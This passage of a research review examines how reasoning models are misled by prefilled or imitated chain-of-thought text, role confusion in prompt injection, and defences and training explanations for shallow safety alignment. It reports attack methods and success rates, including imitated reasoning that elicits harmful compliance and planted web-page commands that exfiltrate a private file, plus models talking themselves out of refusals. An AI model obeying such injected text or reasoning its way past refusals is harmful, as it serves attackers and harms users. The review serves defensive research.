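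That explanation is plausible, but the paraphrases weren't always faithful. In a sample of 100 from each subject, another language model judged 98% of the science paraphrases equivalent to the originals, but only 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic. Lost detail could account for some of the errors. Using the models' internal activity, a simple classifier could tell paraphrased reasoning from the model's own with up to 99.6% accuracy. That activity therefore reflected the change in style, but this doesn't show whether the models used the information.

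Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, found another case where changing the form of valid reasoning lowered accuracy. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly written solutions to school mathematics problems. When they changed the units midway, for example from minutes to seconds, but kept the calculation valid, even mid-sized models lost more than 5% in accuracy. Arithmetic errors lowered accuracy by 50–60% in small models and by much less in large ones. This is indirect evidence about reasoning models, because the partial solutions were ordinary text rather than a model's separate chain of thought.

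Even when a model recovers, its reasoning can become much longer. Not counting the inserted text, adding a single Wikipedia passage lengthened the chain of thought by 53% to 665%, depending on the model. A wrong step added 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models. The ninth, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote several times as much after every alteration, including a correct step from another model, so its extra length probably had little to do with errors. Paraphrasing shortened the chain in seven models, by 22% to 62%, and greatly lengthened it in the other two. A cap on reasoning length would limit the extra text, but it could also stop a model before it recovers.

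### Why the results disagree

In some of these experiments, models follow bad reasoning with little resistance, while in one they are largely unaffected by it. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because several models showed both results. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) provides the best evidence on other explanations because it varies several conditions within one experiment.

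Li and Goyal tested 15 open-weight models. They let each model start reasoning about a problem, then inserted a passage that the same model had written about a different question. They varied the passage's length and position. One set consisted of 200 mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight of its attempts.

Von Recum's team kept only problems that every model could solve, so that a wrong answer would point to the alteration rather than to a problem that was too hard. This choice raises the recovery rate. When Li and Goyal chose problems for each model separately, average recovery was about 66% on problems the model always solved and 32% on those it solved once in eight attempts. Much of that gap is unsurprising, because a model that gets back to a hard problem still has to solve it. But average recovery was only 74.9% even on the 200 problems that every model always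 solved, so easy problems alone can't explain the recovery rates close to 100% that von Recum's team found.

Models may also recover in mathematics because an answer there can be checked, whereas a decision to help with a harmful request can't be checked in the same way. The evidence for this is thin. Yang and colleagues found severe losses on questions with definite answers, and Li and Goyal found lower recovery in programming (59.1% on average) than in mathematics. But an answer that an experimenter can look up may still be hard for the model to verify. Mathematical errors could be easier to notice, since a wrong sum conflicts with the numbers in the problem, while an overly helpful tone need not conflict with anything in the request. None of these experiments tests that difference in isolation.

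The evidence that timing affects recovery is much stronger. In Li and Goyal's experiment, average recovery was 56% when the passage came before the model had written anything, and between 77% and 81% when it came a fifth of the way through or later. This is surprising at first, because models mostly restate the question in their opening lines.

Li and Goyal suspected that restating the question helped the model recover, so they repeated the test but kept the model's first paragraph, which contained the restatement. Recovery from the earliest distractions rose from 56% to about 84%. The user's question was in the prompt both times, so the paragraph added no new information. Restating the question in the chain of thought seems to help the model return to it.

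This explains much of the gap between the other two studies. Yang and colleagues supplied the start of the chain, so the model had written nothing of its own. Von Recum's team never intervened before the 10% mark and, apart from the paraphrase, left the model's earlier steps unchanged. Those steps usually included the question and some correct work on it.

Timing also helps explain why the studies disagree about model size. Von Recum's team found that larger models recovered better, but Yang and colleagues found that the smallest model did 1.3 times as well as the largest after short irrelevant passages. Li and Goyal found both patterns in the distilled Qwen models, where the larger model recovered better only once it had reasoning of its own to return to. When the distraction came at the start, the 1.5B model recovered 44% of the time and the 32B model 21%. When it came 60% of the way through,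 the rates were 67% and 90.5%.

Neither model size nor general ability fully explains recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics scores in Li and Goyal's experiment but recovered 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B scored far lower on the same benchmarks and recovered 98.4% of the time.

The amount of altered text probably matters too, but the evidence is less complete. Most of von Recum's alterations changed one step, while Li and Goyal's standard distraction was a fifth of a chain of thought. Doubling it to two fifths lowered average recovery by only about four points, which suggests that extra length matters little once the distraction is long. How much recovery drops between one sentence and a fifth of a chain remains unclear. QwQ-32B was right 99.1% of the time after five separate wrong steps, but recovered from Li and Goyal's longer distractions 79.7% of the time. The two tests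 differ in other ways, including the problems and the kind of distraction, so length may be only part of the reason.

The safety results need a further explanation, because the models hadn't lost track of the question. The openings that Peng and colleagues supplied were about the user's own request, and the wrong solutions in Yang and colleagues' experiment were also about the question asked. In both experiments, the supplied text came first and set the direction, before the model had done any sound reasoning of its own. In von Recum's experiment, the wrong step came after correct work, so the models could compare the two.

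An outsider who prefills a chain of thought puts the model in the position that Peng and colleagues tested, so the high recovery rates that von Recum's team found in 2026 offer little reassurance about that kind of attack. Von Recum's team didn't use harmful requests, and its models had already shown that they could reach the right answer. A model with weak safety training may have no reliable refusal to return to, even if it recovers well on mathematics problems.

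## Why does a model trust text that resembles its own reasoning?

Injected reasoning sits in the model's own chain of thought, so it is unsurprising that the model builds on it. The model's trust in imitated reasoning is harder to explain. That text is correctly labeled as coming from outside the model, so a model that relied on the labels would treat it as someone else's claim.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that a model infers who is speaking mostly from how the text sounds, and less from its label. The paper applies this to prompt injection in general, where text from a source with little authority gains the authority of a more trusted one. By this account, imitated reasoning works because it sounds like the model's own, just as a command hidden in a web page works because it sounds like a user's.

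A model may weigh a user's argument and reject it, but it tends to act on text that passes for its own reasoning, because it seems to have already decided what the text says. In an online write-up of the paper, Ye and colleagues point out that reasoning would be useless if the model had to work out its conclusions again each time it relied on them.

### Reading a role from the activations

To test this account, the researchers needed to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text internally. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property from those numbers. Ordinary conversations make poor training material for a role probe, because text labelled as reasoning also sounds like reasoning, and the probe could learn either. Ye and colleagues separated the two as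 follows:

1. They took 250 passages of neutral web text, each 1,024 tokens long.
2. They made five copies of each passage, identical except for the label: system, user, reasoning, answer or tool.
3. They ran all 1,250 copies through the model and recorded the activations of the passage's own tokens, leaving out those of the label.
4. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to tell from a single token's activations which label its copy had carried.
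5. They applied the classifier, without further training, to real conversations.

If h stands for a token's activations, the classifier has a list of weights w_r and a constant b_r for each role r, and it computes

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

where the sum runs over all five roles, so the five probabilities add up to 1. The probability for the reasoning role is the token's reasoning score (the paper's word is "CoTness"), and the probability for the user role is its user score. Because the training copies differed only in their labels, the probe could learn only the trace that a label leaves in the activations.

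The researchers then analysed a short gardening conversation with gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model. With the correct labels in place, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the answers. When they removed every label, the same reasoning still scored 83%. When they labelled the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning scored 85%, and its user score was only 2%. If the reasoning score depended on the labels, it should have fallen sharply in the second and third cases.

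Those three figures come from one conversation with one model. A broader test relabelled users' messages as tool output, using 200 conversations and four open-weight models. The relabelled messages still scored 76% to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output. This is good evidence about commands hidden in web pages but weaker evidence about imitated reasoning. The probes work only where a model's activations separate the roles cleanly. Ye and colleagues report that every model they examined separated user text from answers, but fewer separated out reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b was unusually good at it.

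The position of text in the input competes with its label, as style does. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the input scored close to 100% as system text even without a label, while a correctly labelled system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why system messages often fail to take priority over users' instructions.

### What the models did

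The behavioural test covered six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. They complied with at most 4% of StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests when asked plainly, and OpenAI's published figures for standard jailbreaks were equally low. When each request was sent in a single user message with imitated reasoning, the average attack success rate was about 60%. The rate exceeded 80% for o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, and ranged from 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 family.

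The same thing happened when the text came through a tool. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a planted command to send out a private file. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding imitated reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model tested.

Ye and colleagues then varied the imitated reasoning to find out what made it work. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. This is evidence against the idea that the arguments persuaded the models. Removing the style of the model's reasoning while trying to keep the argument intact cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

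The second result shows that style matters a great deal, but not why, because rewording changes many things at once. Style can also affect a model without any confusion about the source. In von Recum's experiment, the paraphrases made models express less doubt, although the text stayed in the chain of thought. A similar effect could explain some of the fall from 61% to 10%.

### Does measured confusion predict success?

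If role confusion explains these attacks, they should succeed more often when the probe's scores are higher. On gpt-oss-20b, imitated reasoning had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's own reasoning and 29% for the reworded versions. Across all 626 attempts (313 requests, each tried with both versions), the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest scores to 90% in the group with the highest.

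This apparent dose-response curve pools two sets of texts that already differed sharply in both score and success, so much of it may only reflect that difference. A better test is whether the score predicts success among texts of the same style, and in a replication described below it did not.

The agent experiment is cleaner because the planted command never changed. The researchers varied only the text around it, using 212 framings, some of which claimed a source for the command. They measured the user score of the command alone, before the model had written anything. In 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest.

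A framing that attributes the command to the user might work better as an attack regardless of what happens inside the model, so Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that included both the user score and the role that the framing claimed. The user score still predicted success when the claimed role was held fixed. Each rise of ten percentage points in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, which would turn a 20% chance into about 31%.

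### Is the confusion a cause?

Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who tests systems by attacking them), repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card. The effects went in the same direction as in the original experiments but differed in size. Mogford was unsure about the mechanism, because the probe might detect a reliable sign of the model's behavior rather than its cause.

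Mogford tested whether the reasoning score affects compliance by steering the model, which means changing its activations directly while leaving the text alone. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the score but hardly changed how often the model complied with 16 harmful requests. In a control experiment, steering along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks also had little effect. The method may therefore have been too weak to change the model's behaviour, so the first result doesn't rule out that the score affects compliance.

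Mogford next copied the activations of reworded text into runs with the original style. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size reduced it just as much. Two other observations are evidence against the role-confusion account but do not refute it. About 95% of the difference in activations between the two styles lay outside the directions that the probe uses, and the reasoning score no longer predicted success when style was held fixed.

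Charles Ye, commenting on the forum LessWrong as charlescye, accepted much of this. Ye had tried steering and got promising results, but they turned out not to be robust. Ye also agreed that the style experiment was harder to interpret than the agent experiment. But Ye distinguished the claim that role confusion causes prompt injection from the claim that the direction found by the probe controls behaviour. The paper doesn't make the second claim, and the probe serves only to measure role confusion.

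For the second claim, Ye used instrumental variables, a method from economics. When researchers can't manipulate a suspected cause directly, they find something that shifts it and check whether the outcome changes too. In the agent experiment, the framing is what shifts the suspected cause. Any rival explanation would have to vary with the real labels when the content is fixed, respond to false claims about the source, and influence whether the model complies. Ye argues that anything meeting all three conditions would be the role itself or part of it.

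The argument narrows the possible explanations, but it assumes that the framing affects compliance only by changing the perceived role. A framing might also make a command more prominent in a long web page, for example, and this could raise the success rate separately, even if the framing also raises the user score. Controlling for the claimed role doesn't rule that out.

A later steering experiment on gpt-oss-20b gives more direct evidence for the user role. Shifting a planted command's activations towards those the same command produces when it is attributed to the user raised the attack success rate from almost zero to nearly 80%. Shifting them the opposite way cut the success rate of otherwise successful attacks to almost zero. The direction of the shift came from claims about the command's source rather than from writing style, so the causal question remains open for imitated reasoning.

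Even with more data, a linear probe can show only that activations contain a pattern, not that the model uses it. A reasoning score of 85% under a user label also doesn't prove that the model has lost the information about the label, which could be in a part of the activations that the probe doesn't read. The paper's statement that the boundary "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations, therefore goes further than the probes can support.

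Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a similar gap between reading a role and changing behaviour, so a signal that researchers can read easily may be a poor place to intervene. They defined role differently, as whether a command was an instruction to carry out or data to process. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a probe could make that distinction even when cues such as quotation marks pointed the wrong way. But edits along the same direction barely changed the success rate of attacks on an agent, which stayed near 35%. Edits along a different direction, estimated from earlier attacks that had succeeded or failed in the same setting, lowered it to 21%.

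Probing requires access to a model's weights, so the evidence for role confusion in o4-mini and GPT-5 is only behavioural. Ye's team first developed the attack for an OpenAI red-teaming contest, and all six models in the behavioural test came from OpenAI, whose reasoning models had a distinctive style at the time. Models with a less recognisable style might respond differently.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) provides some evidence from other model families. It adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B to measure how much planted text resembled system text, and compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless inputs. The comparison used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

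| Measure | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to system text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention drawn to the planted text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

Successful attacks had higher role scores, as the role-confusion account predicts, although the difference on Gemma was small. A measure of how far the model's attention had moved from the user's task to the planted text was better at identifying successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey caution that differences in wording, length or attack type could explain part of the pattern, and they didn't test imitated reasoning separately.

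### Defences that strengthen the labels

If models give labels too little weight, one remedy is to make the labels influence the model more. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels and delimiters as useful engineering practices that don't create a hard security boundary. Several recent defences therefore change how the model represents or processes text from different sources. For instance, *LTBD* (2026) trains four special delimiters that mark where trust changes and leaves the model itself unchanged.

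Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, went further and built the distinction into attention, the operation that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. A model has many attention heads that do this in parallel. Ordinarily a head gives token j a score s_j and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The defence multiplies each token's share by a gate g_j between 0 and 1, which depends on how far the application trusts the token's source:

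a_j = g_j · exp(s_j) / Σ_k g_k · exp(s_k)

Suppose an attention head gives equal scores to one token from the user and one from a web page. Each token would normally get half of the attention, but with gates of 1 for the user and 0.1 for the web page, the user's token gets 91%. Each head has its own trained gates, so some heads can filter out commands in a web page while others still process its content. On gpt-oss-20b, this meant training only 18,432 parameters.

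The researchers tested the defence with an attacking model trained through reinforcement learning to rewrite planted commands until they worked. The best attacker succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended gpt-oss-20b and 85% against a version trained with SecAlign, an established method that teaches a model to prefer answers that ignore planted commands. It succeeded 10% of the time against the gated version. On Llama-3.3-70B, the three success rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. An attacker with full access to the weights could still succeed 50% of the time against the gated gpt-oss-20b, using about three times as much computation.

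The gates also improved role perception as measured by Ye's probes. The gated model recognised tool output far more accurately, and planted commands had lower user scores. This result suggests that a small change to a model can make it much better at distinguishing its own privileged text from untrusted input, at least when that input is tool output. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had taken the role-confusion paper as confirmation that models cannot make this distinction.

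The protection has drawbacks. On one set of agent tasks, the gated Llama completed 18% of ordinary jobs, down from 34%. In another test, the gated gpt-oss-20b told the user about planted instructions only 3% of the time, compared with 11% for the original, so it more often ignored attacks without reporting them.

A more basic limitation is that the gates can help against imitated reasoning in a web page, but not when the user types it, because the user's messages and the model's own reasoning usually both count as trusted, and the gates treat them alike. An application could give users less trust, but the model would still have to follow their legitimate instructions, so it couldn't ignore their text as it would a command in a web page.

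*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) protects agents that store notes in a memory, where an attacker can plant forged reasoning for later use. It checks the memory against what the agent did instead of relying on the model's judgement. An earlier defence stopped the basic forgeries but almost none of the reworded ones, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on GPT models and 44% on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Checking the memory cut the attacks' success rate to zero on all three models tested.

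The higher success on stronger models complicates the role-confusion account. The paper attributes it to better reading comprehension, since the reworded forgeries relied on implication. Meaning evidently mattered in that case, whereas in Ye's experiments an absurd argument did about as well as a plausible one. The defence also works only against claims that can be checked. A record of past actions can show that a claimed step never took place, but it can't refute imitated reasoning that only argues that a request is harmless.

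Developers of closed models appear to have taken a different approach. Ye and colleagues write that the leading closed models can now mostly resist their attack, which they tested on models from late 2025. The newer models seem to do this by detecting that the text differs in style from their own reasoning. Because this defence still relies on style, an attacker who imitates the style more closely might get past it.

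Ye, writing as charlescye, suspects that heavy training against such attacks also makes models rely less on their genuine reasoning. The evidence is an anecdotal observation that models that are good at noticing tampered text also seem better at resisting prompt injection. If Ye is right, this training weakens the link between a model's chain of thought and its later actions, which people depend on when they monitor the chain for signs of trouble.

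## Why does reinforcement learning leave this weakness open?

Reasoning models often continue from an unsafe opening in their chain of thought as if it were sound. Reinforcement learning could teach them to check the text there before relying on it, whoever wrote it, because training rewards good answers and checking should produce more of them.

Researchers have proposed four explanations, more than one of which can be true. The model may rarely see such openings in training. Requests that it already refuses may stop producing a training signal. The reward may depend only on the answer, not on whether the model examined its reasoning. Finally, safety training may change little beyond the first few words of a response.

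### Openings that training rarely visits

In on-policy training, a model learns only from text that it has just produced. If R(x, a) is the reward that answer a earns on prompt x, training tries to raise

average reward = Σ_r p(r | x) · Σ_a p(a | x, r) · R(x, a)

The inner sum measures how well the model does after writing reasoning r, and the outer sum weights that by how often the model writes r. Reasoning that the model almost never writes therefore has almost no influence on training, however badly the model answers after it.

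Suppose an unsafe opening arises once in 10,000 rollouts. A training run of 80,000 rollouts (10,000 prompts with eight attempts each) would include it about eight times, whereas an attacker who can write the opening supplies it every time. Training sets also mix subjects, which lowers the count further. Only 1,000 of the 5,000 prompts that Peng and colleagues used were harmful requests. With that mix, only 16,000 of the 80,000 rollouts would respond to harmful requests, so the opening would appear once or twice on average, with about a 20% chance of never appearing.

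Training can make such openings even rarer. A model can earn more reward either by answering safely after a bad opening or by no longer writing one. Both changes look like progress in an ordinary safety test, but only the first helps against an attacker who supplies the opening. As bad openings become rarer, the model also gets fewer chances to practise recovering from them.

Coverage is the best supported of the four explanations because Peng and colleagues tested it directly and found that models resisted flawed openings much better when their training included them. But a neural network doesn't learn about each opening separately, so practice on the small mistakes it often makes could carry over to an opening it has never seen. Qwen3-4B's loss of about 19 points after unsafe openings suggests that this carryover isn't always enough.

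Research on ordinary mistakes supports the same conclusion. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models missed errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from someone else. Its measure of this blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both now old models. The paper links the problem to training data with few examples of error correction. It also found that models could correct their own errors when a brief expression of doubt was added after the error, so they had the knowledge but didn't use it.

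Something similar seems to hold for harmful text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) measured how clearly a model's activations separated harmful responses from harmless ones as the response grew longer. The separation became clearer with length at special tokens that the researchers inserted to read it, but much less so at the tokens of the response itself. A model that is well into a harmful answer may therefore have the information it needs to stop but not have been trained to act on it.

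### Requests that stop teaching

Many reasoning models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several rollouts of the same prompt. Each rollout gets an advantage, a number that says how strongly the update should make it more or less likely:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / sd

Here R_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation (sd) are taken over the rewards of the whole group. For example, a group might contain eight responses to a harmful request, with a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. If seven are safe, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each safe response then gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the unsafe one about −2.65, so the unsafe response has as much weight as the seven safe ones combined.

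If all eight are safe, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The algorithm then sets all the advantages to zero, and the group has no effect on what the model learns from reward. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts that produce such groups zero-variance prompts.

Groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail provide no training signal, and they become common as a model gets safer. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, fewer than 1% of groups lack signal if the model refuses half the time. That share rises to 78% at a refusal rate of 97%, and to over 99% at a refusal rate of 99.9%.

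Some algorithms drop these prompts. One approach, dynamic sampling, generates attempts for more prompts than it needs and discards those whose attempts all earn the same reward (*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, 2026). Peng and colleagues trained with an algorithm of this type. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar filter before reinforcement learning begins, removing harmful requests that the model already handles well and favouring those of moderate difficulty. With randomly chosen data, training never stabilised. Dropping easy prompts is sensible, but the model then learns nothing more from requests it always refuses.

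*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed the loss of signal in practice. It identified 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts at each. Training on these problems produced no advantage signal, and the updates came mainly from the KL penalty, a term that many algorithms include to limit how far a model drifts from an earlier version of itself. Such prompts can therefore still limit this drift if the algorithm keeps them in training.

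Under a pass-or-fail reward, recovering from an unsafe opening can never get a positive advantage on a request that the model otherwise always refuses. Suppose one of the eight attempts happens to start with an unsafe opening, while the other seven start safely and end in refusals. If the model follows the unsafe opening, the whole attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. The update then discourages both the opening and what came after it, but the group contains no example of a better way to continue from that opening. If the model recovers instead, all eight attempts succeed, so the recovery gets an advantage of zero.

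It is less certain how often real safety training reaches this point. Many reward models give graded scores, which seldom agree exactly, so the training signal doesn't disappear. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences. If seven refusals score 0.91 and the eighth scores 0.90, their advantages are again +0.38 and −2.65. The model keeps learning, but only about which refusals the reward model scores higher, and that may have nothing to do with resisting bad reasoning.

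### Reward for the answer alone

If the reward depends only on the final answer, two chains of thought that reach the same answer receive the same reward, even if only one checks its assumptions. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) analyses this case mathematically. Because every route to a correct answer receives the same reward, a model may learn an easy one, such as guessing the answer and then justifying it.

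Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning, both before and after this kind of training. They cut the chain of thought short at successive points and made the model answer immediately. At each point, they compared the probability of the model's final answer with its probability after the full chain. If the probability hardly changes wherever they cut, the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began.

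Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 reasoning tasks with a reward for correct answers only. Accuracy rose, but in 19 of the 40 tasks the answer depended less on the reasoning after training. In 18 tasks the final dependence score was below 0.1, which is close to no dependence. Dependence rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the tasks with the least useful reasoning, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

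If a model's answers depend little on its reasoning, the reasoning explains them poorly, but changing it should also do little to steer the model. The weakness described here requires answers that depend heavily on reasoning the model hasn't checked. Experiments by Yu and colleagues show that rewarding only the final answer doesn't determine how strongly that answer depends on the reasoning, but they don't show that it makes models rely on reasoning without checking it. Yu and colleagues also found that a little supervised training on good reasoning beforehand, or an extra reward for dependence, strengthens this dependence. Either method could make a model easier to attack if the model used its reasoning more without also checking it, though nobody appears to have tested this.

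Sun and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They trained distilled DeepSeek models to be safe and scored the answers and the reasoning separately on the Beyond Safe Answer benchmark. Two comparison methods, GRPO and the older PPO, used a single reward for whether the response was safe. Their method, SAVeR², used separate rewards for assessing the request's safety in the reasoning, avoiding harmful content throughout, keeping the reasoning and answer consistent, and giving a useful reply. The table gives the percentage that passed.

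| Training | 7B, answers | 7B, reasoning | 14B, answers | 14B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 24.6 | 85.1 | 38.4 |
| PPO, single reward | 97.4 | 46.0 | 98.3 | 12.3 |
| GRPO, single reward | 98.8 | 27.3 | 99.9 | 40.9 |
| SAVeR² | 98.9 | 77.9 | 99.8 | 76.3 |

With a single reward, nearly all the answers became safe while most of the reasoning still failed. In one case the reasoning got much worse as the answers improved. The last three rows would score almost the same on a test of answers alone.

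The methods differ in more than the reward, but Sun and colleagues also removed rewards from the 7B model's training one at a time. When they removed the reward for assessing safety in the reasoning, a combined score for reasoning and answers fell from 78.0 to 52.1, and the safety score on StrongREJECT fell from 99.6 to 93.7. Rewarding the reasoning therefore seems to improve the answers as well.

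Having the judge read the reasoning isn't enough by itself. DeepSeek's safety reward model scored R1's reasoning and answer together, but in the same benchmark 94.6% of R1's answers passed and only 38.0% of its reasoning did. A single overall verdict may overlook bad reasoning when the answer is good. SAVeR² raised the pass rates on the full 671-billion-parameter model to 98.8% for answers and 73.0% for reasoning.

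These results support the claim that an answer-only reward does not account for the quality of the reasoning. They are weaker evidence about attacks, because the models wrote their own reasoning in every test. A model could learn to write a proper safety assessment when it starts from scratch and still fail to assess an opening that someone else wrote.

### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

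The oldest of the four explanations predates most reasoning models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared aligned models with their base models and found that safety training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few output tokens. When a model was pushed past the usual opening of a refusal, it behaved largely like its base model. Qi, Panda and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment and used it to explain why prefills worked so well.

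Their experiments showed that alignment was shallow without fully explaining why training makes it so. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace it to the way models learn from stock refusals. A base model may be unlikely to start a refusal, but it can finish one easily, so the later words leave it little to learn. The proof has five steps:

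1. Assume that after some position t_c, the base model already gives each next token of the training response a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small.
2. A model calculates these probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. When one token has nearly all the probability, a small change in the logits hardly changes the probabilities. If A is the matrix that records this sensitivity, its squared size is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², which is less than 2ε.
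3. Training changes the weights, and the weights change the logits. If the second effect has a size of at most C, the effect of the weights on the late probabilities is smaller than C · √(2ε).
4. Tokens after t_c therefore contribute little to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. Most of it comes from the tokens before t_c, which start the refusal.
5. After a small update the late probabilities have barely moved, so the assumption still holds with a slightly larger ε. Repeating the argument covers many updates, and at the end the late probabilities remain close to the base model's.

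In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the correct token's logit is 1 minus the token's probability. The gradient is 0.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99.

How well this describes real models depends on the assumption in the first step. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities in two Llama models and found that they rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. The same formula then gives a push of about 0.5 on a late token, which is smaller than at the start but still substantial. The bound in the second step becomes 1, which every possible set of probabilities satisfies. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption, but argue, fairly, that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, which offers many ways of saying the same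 thing.

The theorem also requires each update to be smaller when there are more of them, so the total change in the weights stays below a fixed limit. The conclusion that late tokens hardly change comes partly from this limit.

A more important limitation for reasoning models is that Lyu and colleagues don't prove the theorem for online reinforcement learning, where the model produces new attempts as it learns. Their proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse responses. A chain of thought is also less predictable than a stock refusal, so the assumption may fit it less well.

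Even DPO doesn't have to produce shallow alignment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed how training progressed through its examples and measured how strongly the trained models suppressed each token of an unsafe response. Total suppression was about three times that of standard DPO in all three models tested. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, it rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on average, and the models also resisted prefills better. But Lyu and colleagues found that outside text can redirect an answer even after a refusal is well under way, so longer refusals don't solve the whole problem.

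*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) comes closer to reinforcement learning because it analyzes a model trained to reduce the expected harm of its own samples. In this analysis, h_t is the harm of a response averaged over the ways the model might continue from the first t tokens. Young proves that the gradient from position t is the average covariance between h_t and the change in log probability of the token at that position. A token therefore produces a training signal only if the choice of that token affects how harmful the response will be. Once the earlier tokens have determined how harmful the response will be, a point Young calls the harm horizon, later tokens produce no signal.

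The average runs over beginnings that the model writes itself, so the result also contains the coverage problem. Take the earlier hypothetical model, which refuses 99% of the time after cautious reasoning but only 10% of the time after the 2% of its reasoning that leans towards helping. If an unsafe answer counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the variance of harm splits into three parts:

- The choice between the two kinds of reasoning accounts for 57% of the variance.
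- What happens after cautious reasoning accounts for 36%.
- What happens after reasoning that leans towards helping accounts for 7%.

Young shows that the variance arising at each position limits the size of the gradient there. In this example, only 7% of the variance comes from the situation an attacker would create, even though the model behaves worst there.

Young's analysis is theoretical, and Young lists many limits to it. It assumes that training can measure harm perfectly. It also shows where training applies pressure, not how the model will behave, and a base model might already be safe at later positions. Because all positions share the same weights, training can also change late tokens by accident, though Young proves that past the horizon those changes are unrelated to harm. The horizon could lie much later in a reasoning model than in an ordinary chatbot, since the model may go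 back and forth in its chain of thought before settling on an answer.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) also traces shallow alignment to gradients that concentrate on early positions and fade later. Three separate analyses therefore agree on the general mechanism, and the original observation about chatbots is solid. The explanation is plausible but unproven for reasoning models aligned with online reinforcement learning.

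### When harmless training weakens refusals

Safety training fails to remove the weakness, and other training can make it worse. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied models that had learned to reason about mathematics, science or code from training data with no harmful material. When given a plainly harmful request, the models often argued themselves out of refusing, even without an attack. Typically, they recognised in their chain of thought that the request was harmful, then assumed the user had an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned.

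The models had learned to reason in different ways:

| Training for reasoning | Models |
|---|---|
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | R1-distilled Qwen-7B and Llama-8B |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning examples | s1.1, in sizes of 7B, 14B and 32B |
| Reinforcement learning only | UniReason-Qwen3-14B and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B |
| Both | Phi-4-mini-reasoning |

Fewer than 5% of the base models' answers to StrongREJECT's requests were harmful, compared with between 60% and 95% of the reasoning models' answers. Yong and Bach used a low threshold for harm, 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), and limited the chain of thought to 500 tokens. Self-jailbreaking accounted for only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers.

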